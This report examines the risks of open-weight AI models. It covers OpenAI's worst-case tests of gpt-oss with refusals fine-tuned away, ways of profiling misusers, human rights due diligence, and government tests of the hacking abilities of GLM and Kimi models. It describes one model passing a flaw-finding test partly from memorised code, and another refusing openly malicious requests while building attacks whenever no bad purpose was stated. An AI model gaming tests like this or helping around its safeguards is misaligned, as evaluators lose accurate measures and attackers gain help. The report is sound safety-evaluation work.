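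For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program. They trained the model on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate professional-level set, allowing 12 attempts at each. The extra training raised the score only slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the modified model scored three points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to chain several steps into a full attack, no model succeeded unaided.

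Removing refusals could not improve these scores, since the original model never refused the cyber tasks. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security itself. This offers limited reassurance, because developers are working hard to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers. Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox just over a year later.

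Using a version of the formula above that allows for correlated attempts, the researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but somebody trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The model could therefore be dangerous for searching published code but nearly useless for attacking a live system unnoticed.

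### What OpenAI concluded, and how far the evidence supports it

The study found that releasing gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 on average. Zhang reports only the first part of this conclusion, that the release could add new biological capabilities. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be small and said their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They didn't set out to determine its overall level of risk, which OpenAI decides separately. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning.

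The finding that gpt-oss added little depended partly on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open-weight comparison, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process. According to the model card, their performance showed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art on biosecurity tests. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger step. This release is a real case of the moving baseline described in the fraud example.

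The comparisons were also skewed in opposite directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which exaggerated what gpt-oss added. In biology, however, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent a misuser who gets round every safeguard. Real users of o3 face refusals and account bans, so this comparison understated what publishing the weights adds over selling access.

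"Worst case" is also a slightly generous description. The researchers list several ways a misuser might do better, including more varied training data and more elaborate software around the model. Their result is a lower bound on what a misuser could achieve, though a much higher one than a test of the released model would give. It approximates an upper bound only if few misusers can match OpenAI's training methods. That was a reasonable assumption in August 2025, but it weakens every year the model stays in circulation, because training methods improve and get cheaper.

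OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. The review changed the results in at least one way. An earlier version of the test on published protocols had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. An error in this test could have changed the final classification, because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using.

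METR's unresolved complaint was that OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High in advance but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justify the "below High" rating. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had to limit itself to changes OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It had to leave out the case of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which could increase dangerous abilities without anyone intending harm.

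### Describing the misuser first

Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on who is trying, and many developers say little about the misusers they have in mind. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies. Magic, a small AI developer, described a misuser as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe a misuser, and others used phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

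Zhang describes a threat actor by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table shows these for one of his examples, a criminal group of five people who want money quickly.

| Attribute | Range | The group | What this means for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Typing prompts to inventing new methods | Builds software around models but doesn't alter their weights | Let testers add tools, but not fine-tune |
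| Domain knowledge | None to mastery | Knows the basic concepts and can follow instructions | Check whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge |
| Organisation | A lone person to an institution of 100 or more | An informal leader, no fixed roles | Have several people share the work over linked sessions |
| Infrastructure | Public resources to large facilities | Commercial tools and rented servers | Provide similar tools and servers |
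| Money | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million | Set a computing budget in that range |
| Time | Under a day to over six months | A day to a week | Stop after a week |

The natural choice for this group is an uplift trial or a red-teaming exercise with ordinary tools and a one-week deadline. If one member learns to alter a model's weights and nothing else about the group changes, its technical sophistication rises by one level. The right test is then a worst-case test, because the released model's refusals are no longer good evidence of what the group could do. This test would still be smaller than OpenAI's, with a budget of at most $1 million and a limit of one week.

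If the original group had six months instead of a week, the testers would not need to change the model, but they would have to allow far more attempts. A score based on 12 attempts would probably be too low.

Profiles like this fit open-weight models imperfectly, because the five criminals may be able to download a version that someone else has already modified to remove its refusals. It is therefore safer to give even unskilled test participants a modified copy. OpenAI's study did something similar. Its threshold concerned novices, but its simulated misuser was an expert with millions of dollars. This makes sense if the expert prepares the model and novices then use it.

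Zhang's levels are also rough. He based the money levels largely on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For the time levels, he combined records of how long American terrorists spent preparing with figures on how long hackers stayed inside a network before someone noticed them. He acknowledges that these measure different phases of an attack.

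Even so, writing down a profile exposes omissions. OpenAI's description of its misuser covers skill, data, infrastructure and money, but leaves out how much time the misuser has and how many people help. Zhang wants developers to publish their profiles before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their trial plans, and wants an independent body to check that developers followed them. Without such a commitment, a company could look at its results and then choose to consider only the misusers who had failed.

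### Which developers have tested modified models

Few other developers have reported worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for the most downloaded language model that each of ten leading organisations released in 2025, up to mid-October, and for six image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes. They found reports of tests on a modified model only in the gpt-oss documents. There were none for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5 or Stable Diffusion, although modified image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some developers may have run tests without publicly reporting them, and the survey would have missed those.

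Z.ai has since given vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before opening the model more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. That order leaves time for worst-case testing, but doesn't show that anyone did it. Open-weight developers have the least control over their models after release, but Zhang noted in 2026 that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not said publicly which misusers they were worried about.

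Part of the reason may be that nobody has settled how to do these tests. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from choosing training data to tracing copies after release, and four of them concern the testing of modified models:

1. There is no agreed benchmark. Researchers measure the effort needed to break a safeguard in training steps, computing power or examples, and results change with small technical choices, so two studies are often hard to compare.
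2. It is unclear which modifications a worst-case test should include. Most research covers fine-tuning, although people alter models in many other ways, and small changes can sometimes bring out abilities that the developer's standard tests missed.
3. Testing every combination of attack and defence would cost too much, and a safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another. Researchers don't yet know which attacks are worth running and which are redundant.
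4. Testing has to cover a very large number of models. Platforms such as Hugging Face host thousands of derivative models and struggle to find those that break their rules, and fine-tuning each one to see what it could become would be far more expensive than running it once.

The second problem limits what developers can claim before a release, because a test covers only the modifications somebody thought to try. The fourth arises after release, when other people publish their own versions and the developer's results no longer describe the models in use. At the time of Casper and colleagues' survey, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

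## How is the effect on human rights assessed?

A worst-case test can show that a modified model is good at a task, but not who would get hurt if somebody used it for that task, how badly, or who would owe them anything. Those questions are part of human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to people's rights.

The usual reference for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They set out what the UN Human Rights Council expects of every business, whatever its size, but create no new international law. A company should respect all internationally recognised rights, even where local law requires less or the government doesn't enforce it.

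### Who is harmed, how badly, and who is involved

An assessor first identifies whom an activity could harm and which of their rights it could affect. The assessor is trying to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations", so the method already works use by use. The company should consult those people directly. If it can't, the United Nations suggests asking independent experts, including human rights defenders.

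The assessor then rates the severity of each harm by its scale, scope and remediability. Scale means how serious the harm is for the victim, though most people would take the word to mean the number of victims. Scope is how many people suffer the harm, and remediability is how far a remedy could return them to where they were before. The unlawful killing of one person, for example, has the narrowest possible scope but is about as bad as possible in scale and remediability.

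Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Assessors usually estimate likelihood too, but it isn't part of severity. The marginal risk formula gives the same weight to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster as to a certain harm a thousandth as bad, whereas human rights assessors would normally put the possible disaster first.

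Next, the company works out how it is involved in the harm, which determines what it should do. In the table below, leverage means the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its own actions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes | It enables or encourages someone else to do harm | End its contribution and use its leverage to reduce what remains | Yes, alone or with others |
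| Directly linked | Its product is connected to the harm through someone else, but it hasn't contributed | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship | No, though it may help |

The company should then act on its findings, check whether the action worked and tell the public about it. It should repeat the assessment before a launch, when conditions change (for instance, when social tensions rise), and at regular intervals.

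A developer has a duty to address the harm a model does to human rights, even if the model also does good. Better record-keeping at a hospital, for example, doesn't make up for a protester's wrongful arrest. The duty still allows some releases that have a harmful use, because addressing the harm can mean reducing it or putting it right.

### Developers and the rest of the chain

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) applies this method to the whole industry. It draws on interviews, published research and BSR's own unpublished assessments of AI products. BSR is a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so where it draws the limits of a developer's responsibility deserves scrutiny.

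BSR divides the chain into suppliers of data, developers of foundation models, downstream developers who build products on those models, deployers who put the products into use, and individual users. One company can have several of these roles. The scheme has no separate category for the platforms that host models for download, although they matter a great deal for open weights.

Developers of foundation models are several steps away from the people their models affect, and BSR thinks they often can't prevent every harm in the model itself, and sometimes shouldn't try. For example, a children's learning app should never produce a violent threat, but a novelist's writing tool may need to. BSR still treats the choice of how to release a model as one way a developer can contribute to harm. It recommends releasing models in stages, vetting the companies that want access, and using what developers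 learn from due diligence about later uses to decide who gets the model.

BSR expects deployers and users to cause most of the harm from using generative AI. A developer is more likely to cause harm by itself if it builds a tool for an abusive purpose, such as an app that "undresses" people in photographs. Otherwise, the question is usually whether a company contributes to a harm or is only linked to it. To judge this, BSR looks mainly at whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took adequate precautions. If a general image app has no safeguards against nude pictures of real people, its developer probably contributes to the abuse. With proper due diligence and safeguards, the same developer may be only linked to the abuse, and so would not owe the victims a remedy.

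That gives companies a good reason to take precautions, but it is awkward to apply to open-weight models because other people can remove the safeguards. A developer that knows this shouldn't be able to avoid much responsibility by training the model to refuse a few requests before publishing it. Precautions that still work after the model is downloaded, such as keeping harmful material out of the training data, ought to count for more.

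BSR assessed the generative AI industry as a whole and didn't rate particular uses. It found that the scope of harm would almost always be very large, while scale and remediability depended on the context. It also judged that analyzing likelihood would be less informative for an entire industry than for a specific product. "Generative AI" is too broad a category for this kind of assessment, for the same reason that "cyber" is.

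### What states owe

The corporate principles cover only part of the chain, since governments control many of the most serious uses. In June 2026, the UN human rights office published a report on due diligence by states. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca traces the report's argument to older international law, particularly disputes about cross-border pollution. A state has to act on harm it could have foreseen, even if it didn't know about it. Because researchers have documented biased and mistaken automated decisions, a government can't credibly claim ignorance.

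The UN office goes further for sensitive areas such as policing, welfare and migration, where it says a state may have to do without an AI system if it can't adequately assess or reduce the risks. García Salamanca reads this as effectively moving the burden of proof, so that the state has to show its use is safe and the people affected don't have to prove harm.

The recommendations also cover private companies. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the office wants states to regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, and to give people the right to contest decisions made with AI. It also wants stricter rules for public procurement and public registries of the AI systems that authorities use. The registries may matter more than the procurement rules for open-weight models, because a police force that downloads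 a free model and runs it on its own computers may never sign a contract, so the procurement rules might not apply.

Enforcement is the weak point. García Salamanca notes that the office proposes no binding way to make an unwilling state comply, and ends by inviting states to use its advisory services.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a more detailed procedure, which public bodies and companies can adopt voluntarily. (The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union.) It has four elements:

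1. An analysis of the context, which covers the purpose of the system, the people it may affect and the features that make harm more likely.
2. Consultation with those people and others who have a stake.
3. An assessment of the severity and probability of each harm.
4. A plan to reduce the harm and provide remedies, with regular reviews.

The analysis of context considers whether an AI system is a suitable answer to the problem, which technical tests do not cover. It then identifies risk factors in how an organisation intends to apply the system, how others designed it, and how people will run it day to day. With an open-weight model, the developer knows most about the design and the user knows most about the rest, and the two may never have spoken. Guidance on dividing the work between them would help, but the Council of Europe had not yet written the section on roles and responsibilities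 when it published the handbook in April 2026.

### An example: sorting posts about protests

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general text model. A small software firm fine-tunes it to sort social media posts about protests and uploads the derivative model to a hosting platform. A city police force downloads it, runs it on its own computers, and sends officers to investigate anyone whose posts the model flags as planning violence. The case and its numbers are invented.

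The assessor should first ask what the police want to achieve. If they need to know how many people to expect so that they can close the right roads, they can count posts without recording who wrote them. Under BSR's tests, a restriction on a right must have a legitimate purpose, be necessary, be the least intrusive way to achieve that purpose, and not discriminate. Counting posts might pass these tests, but a list of named organisers would fail because the police don't need it to close a road. Preventing violence is also a legitimate purpose, but whether this tool is necessary and proportionate depends on how well it works.

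Suppose the model scans 100,000 posts a month, 100 of which contain real plans for violence. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which makes 1,998 false alarms. The model classifies about 98% of posts correctly, yet about 96% of the posts it flags are harmless. If each false alarm comes from a different person, nearly 2,000 people a month attract police attention for lawful speech. In García Salamanca's account, the UN office warned of this kind of problem when it said that small error rates spread quickly once a system covers a whole population.

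| Right | Who is affected | Scale | Scope | Can anyone put it right? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Everyone whose posts the police collect | Moderate | The authors of up to 100,000 posts a month | Partly: the police can delete records | Certain |
| Free expression and peaceful assembly | People who stop posting or stay at home | Serious | Unknown, possibly very large | Hardly: a missed protest is gone | High if people hear about the system |
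| Equality | Speakers of a dialect or language the model misreads | Serious | Depends on the city | Partly | High unless someone has tested for it |
| Liberty | People the police wrongly detain | Very serious | A small share of the 2,000 | Partly: money doesn't return lost time | Depends on what officers do with a flag |

Wrongful detention ranks first, although it affects the fewest people and, unlike the loss of privacy, is not certain. The ratings would vary by country. Where detained activists disappear, the harm in the last row would be beyond remedy, even with the same model and error rate. The use could also shift from targeting violence to targeting opinions. ITPro's *UN high commissioner calls for ban on harmful AI tools* reports a UN warning that AI can help identify people with particular political leanings.

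Each party is involved in a different way:

| Party | Probable involvement | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Directly linked | It contributes if it could foresee this use and took no serious precautions, or promoted the model to police for it |
| Software firm (the modifier) | Contributes | It comes close to causing the harm if it built the tool to single out lawful protesters |
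| Hosting platform | Directly linked | It contributes if it promotes the model or keeps it up after credible warnings |
| Police | Cause the harm | Careful human review could prevent some of it, but the police remain responsible for the rest |

The police answer for their conduct under the state's human rights obligations, which are stricter than the corporate principles. The developer's position is the most debatable. It has no contract with the police and may not know they have the model. However, the United Nations counts any tie to a state body that is directly linked to a company's products as a business relationship, and a download could well be enough. BSR also holds that everyone in the chain will generally be at least linked to the harm. If the modifier were a hobbyist rather than a firm, the corporate principles wouldn't apply to him, though his uploaded model could do just as much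 damage.

Suppose the police detain a woman for a day over a sarcastic post. A full remedy might include an apology, compensation, deletion of her record and a change that prevents the same mistake. The police owe her most of this. The software firm should correct or withdraw its model and help to compensate her. The platform can take the model down, but the police will still have their copy. If the developer contributed to the harm, it should cooperate, for example by explaining the model's known weaknesses. If it was only linked to the harm, it owes her nothing, though it may choose to help.

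BSR recommends a single point of contact to coordinate a remedy, so that the companies can't keep sending the victim to one another. In this case no company is suited to the job and the police are the accused, so the point of contact would have to be a court, an ombudsman or some other independent public body.

### After the weights are public

A clothing company that finds child labour at a supplier can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. The advice to use leverage, try to gain more of it, and consider leaving if nothing changes works best in this situation. The developer of an open-weight model can't take the model back from a police force that already has the file. It can enforce its licence, if the licence forbids the use and a court agrees. It can also ask platforms to remove the derivative model, publish guidance, and change its next release. None of this has much effect on a force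 that runs the model offline and wants no help. The developer also can't check whether its actions worked.

A developer with little influence over a model after publishing its weights can still have considerable responsibility, because it had complete control until then and chose to give it up. Under the Guiding Principles, leverage helps determine what a company should do about a harm, but a company without leverage is still involved. Companies should also assess the effect on human rights before a launch. For open weights, most of the due diligence has to happen before publication, when the developer can still delay, restrict or cancel the release.

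Nobody can consult the whole world about every possible use. The United Nations says that a company whose value chain is too long to examine in full should identify the areas where the risk is greatest and start there. For a text model, one such area might be policing in countries that jail protesters. The developer could then talk to lawyers and activists who work in those countries, test the model in the local languages, and ask what people there would need if something went wrong, though it would still miss some uses.

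The victim is in a worse position than the developer. To claim a remedy, the detained woman has to learn that a model flagged her post, identify the model, and show that the flag was wrong. The police may keep this information secret. The software firm may be in another country, or may have uploaded its model under a false name. The platform and the developer can each argue that they were only linked to the harm. According to García Salamanca, the UN office found that existing complaint procedures for AI are often non-binding and opaque, and that companies' trade secrets hinder complaints.

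Open weights do give her one advantage. If a court makes the police disclose the exact version they used, her own expert can download it and test how it treats posts like hers. With a closed model, she would probably need the company's cooperation, and the company might have changed the model since.

### Does it matter that others could do the same harm?

Suppose the police in the example already use an older open-weight model, the one that wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, and a new release would cut this to 1%. False alarms would fall from 1,998 to 999 a month. The marginal risk of the new release is therefore negative for this use, and an assessor would count that in the release's favour. But 999 people a month would still come under suspicion for lawful speech. The new model's developer would be involved in what happened to them, and couldn't answer their complaints by pointing out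 that the old model was worse.

The argument for the rights view is that if developers could excuse themselves by saying "somebody else would have supplied it", every developer with an equally good model would be excused, and the woman in the cell would have a claim against none of them. Developers must therefore be responsible for their own conduct even if others would have done the same.

The argument for assessing marginal risk is that the decision to release or withhold a model should make a difference. If withholding the new model protects no protester, the main effect is to keep it from other users, including activists who might use it in their work. An assessor who ignores the baseline could spend months on a harm that the release would not change and miss one that it would make much worse.

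Both views are partly right. Marginal risk measures what a decision changes, while human rights due diligence establishes what a company owes to the people its product harms. The amount of added harm still matters in a rights assessment because it helps determine whether a developer contributed at all. BSR asks whether the company's actions added to the conditions that made the harm possible. If the police already had an equally good model, the developer's model adds little. Similarly, the legal test for aiding a crime that the United Nations describes requires the help to have a substantial effect.

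Added harm is also a sensible way to choose between harms of similar severity, because effort achieves more where the release makes a difference. This is an addition to the Guiding Principles, which rank harms by severity alone, and it shouldn't lower the priority of a grave harm just because that harm is already common.

However, a model with a lower error rate can still do more harm. If the new model is cheap enough for the police to read ten times as many posts, with the same share planning violence, a 1% error rate produces 9,990 false alarms a month and does five times as much harm as the old model.

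### Have developers published such assessments?

It is unclear whether any developer has published a human rights assessment of a specific open-weight release. BSR wrote in February 2025 that few human rights assessments of any kind of AI had been published in full, citing Microsoft's study of its business cloud and AI services as one of them. Others are private, including those BSR used for its own report.

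Meta, a large open-weight developer, published several Llama models in 2024, the year covered by its *Human rights report* (2025). The report's eight priority risks come from a company-wide assessment in 2022, before the first LLaMA appeared, and its list of covered products includes Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and others but not Llama. The report does discuss AI, and credits Meta's open approach with widening access to information and helping people express themselves. These benefits are plausible, but under the Guiding Principles they can't replace an account of the harms.

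A private assessment can still improve a release, but the people at risk can't check it. The United Nations expects companies whose work could do severe harm to report formally on how they address that risk.

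## Do open-weight models help people commit cyberattacks and fraud?

In the second half of 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan published tests of how well open-weight models can hack. The tests measure ability. They don't show how much crime follows from it, and they leave out fraud altogether. "Cyber" covers at least four uses, and the attacker faces a different obstacle in each:

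| Use | What the attacker wants | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A weakness in software that nobody has repaired | Developers who search their own code first |
| Building a working attack | A program that exploits a flaw | Users who install repairs quickly |
| Running a long intrusion | Control of a whole network and its data | Alarms and security staff |
| Deceiving people | Money or passwords | Filters, banks and the victim's own suspicion |

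An attacker may need the first three one after another, but a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Most of the recent evidence concerns three Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (August).

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, analysing finished programs and breaking codes. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten, and eight required at least a decade of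 experience.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In longer tests on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models.

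The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. By contrast, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider lag on Epoch AI's cyber index than Epoch had found for general ability, though it ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on that index. The size of the lag clearly depends on which tests are used.

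AISI says its results probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the models. It also says the results cover only cyber abilities and don't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But the best closed model may be the wrong baseline for judging how much an open-weight model helps an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before they can use their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An open-weight model four months behind the frontier may be the most useful one available to an attacker they turn away.

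An open-weight model is also likely to be cheaper than a closed one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for access to a service, which can keep records of its customers. An attacker who wants privacy has to find his own machines to run the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight high-end graphics processors and expects that number to fall as people release smaller versions.

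### Finding flaws

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding flaws and investigating incidents. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding flaws. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must find known flaws in real source code and prove them by triggering an error. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. Differences of under a point mean very little, so GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was about level with the best closed models on this test.

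A high score on known flaws doesn't reliably mean a model will be as good at finding new ones. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from the IT firm noze, mentions 759 raw crashes that yielded nine confirmed new flaws. An attacker or maintainer has to sort through the rest.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another reason for caution, found by the security firm Irregular. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already reached. A model that remembers the clean version can spot what the testers changed. Memory would probably help much less with a real flaw that has been in the code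 from the start, since the remembered version has the same flaw, and it wouldn't help at all with a company's private code. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects the comparison between open and closed models less than it affects the absolute scores.

The best evidence of real discoveries comes from defenders. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, a large difference for anyone deciding what to repair first. The affected software includes the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The count is Z.ai's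 own and doesn't show how many flaws have been repaired.

Closed models have helped defenders at least as much. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open weights let more people search for flaws, including volunteers who maintain widely used programs but may never qualify for a vetted-access scheme or hear of one. Baptista and Chen (2026) report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The company launched a code-scanning service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could make such scans cheaper.

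How much these models help an attacker also depends on what the attacker could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. But skilled researchers have limited time, and a model that costs a few dollars per attempt makes it worth searching obscure programs that no skilled attacker would have bothered with. This kind of misuse is also very hard to detect, because a flaw carries no trace of the tool used to find it.

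### Turning a flaw into a working attack

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models can exploit software flaws that have already been found. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty version of V8 and the repair, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The best possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run commands of their choosing.

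In July 2026, open-weight models looked weak at exploiting software flaws. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat".

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a test that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October. The open-weight GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of the 41 flaws, and seven of those were arbitrary code execution. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, reached that level on none, and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 on one.

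| Model | Access | American tests, some joint with the UK | Z.ai's tests | Japanese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% alone, 24% in the joint test | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | 32.2% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | About 61% (best of three tries) | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | – | – |
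| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users | 57.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | 76.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | – | 78.0% | – |

The testers used different set-ups, so small differences between columns mean little. But in all three sources, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score within about two months. It also came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only in April and kept from the public because of this ability. By then, the newest closed models were well ahead again.

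The Japanese test nearly led to the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that the model had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the score rose to 8.34. Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. If it had published the first run, it would have wrongly repeated that reassurance about GLM-5.3.

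日本時事新聞 also passes on three cautions from the institute:

- The attacks ran against V8 by itself. A real browser has further layers of protection, so success here doesn't amount to taking over someone's computer.
- All the flaws were already public, and the model may have met descriptions of them in training.
- The marking shows that an attack worked, but not exactly which weakness it used.

The institute also warns that when a model fails a test, that doesn't show it lacks the ability, since people who run open-weight models can change the tools, information and number of attempts the model gets.

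The cost and speed may worry defenders most. The full set of 41 flaws took about 74 hours and $679, or roughly $17 per flaw and $85 for each of the eight top-level successes. Whenever a developer publishes a repair, everyone who hasn't installed it is exposed until they do. An organisation that installs repairs once a month was always taking a risk, but it could count on most attackers lacking the skill to exploit a difficult flaw in that time. It can now count on that much less.

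The Japanese institute suggests that security teams use such results, alongside the usual severity ratings and records of real attacks, to decide what to fix first. A team would check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether it has installed the fix. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this improves decisions.

The safeguards in the released models provided little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, even when testers tried to persuade it to comply. But it never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks that stated no bad purpose. Closed services also have trouble telling security testers from criminals, but they can ask customers who they are.

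### Running a long intrusion

Breaking into a network usually takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, and one failure can end the attempt. AISI tests models on this kind of attack with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack path has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs.

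GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path once in its ten runs, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The closed models were also improving quickly. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

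With one success in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If it is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. However, DeepSeek's model got less far than an older, mid-range Claude model, so its worse performance offsets part of the saving.

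But on a real network, the nine failed attempts might well give the attacker away. AISI's simulation has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal. The joint report concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. Many small firms, schools and clinics probably have networks like that.

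AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the security knowledge for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasts because developers are working to improve planning for ordinary customers, and attackers would also benefit from any gains.

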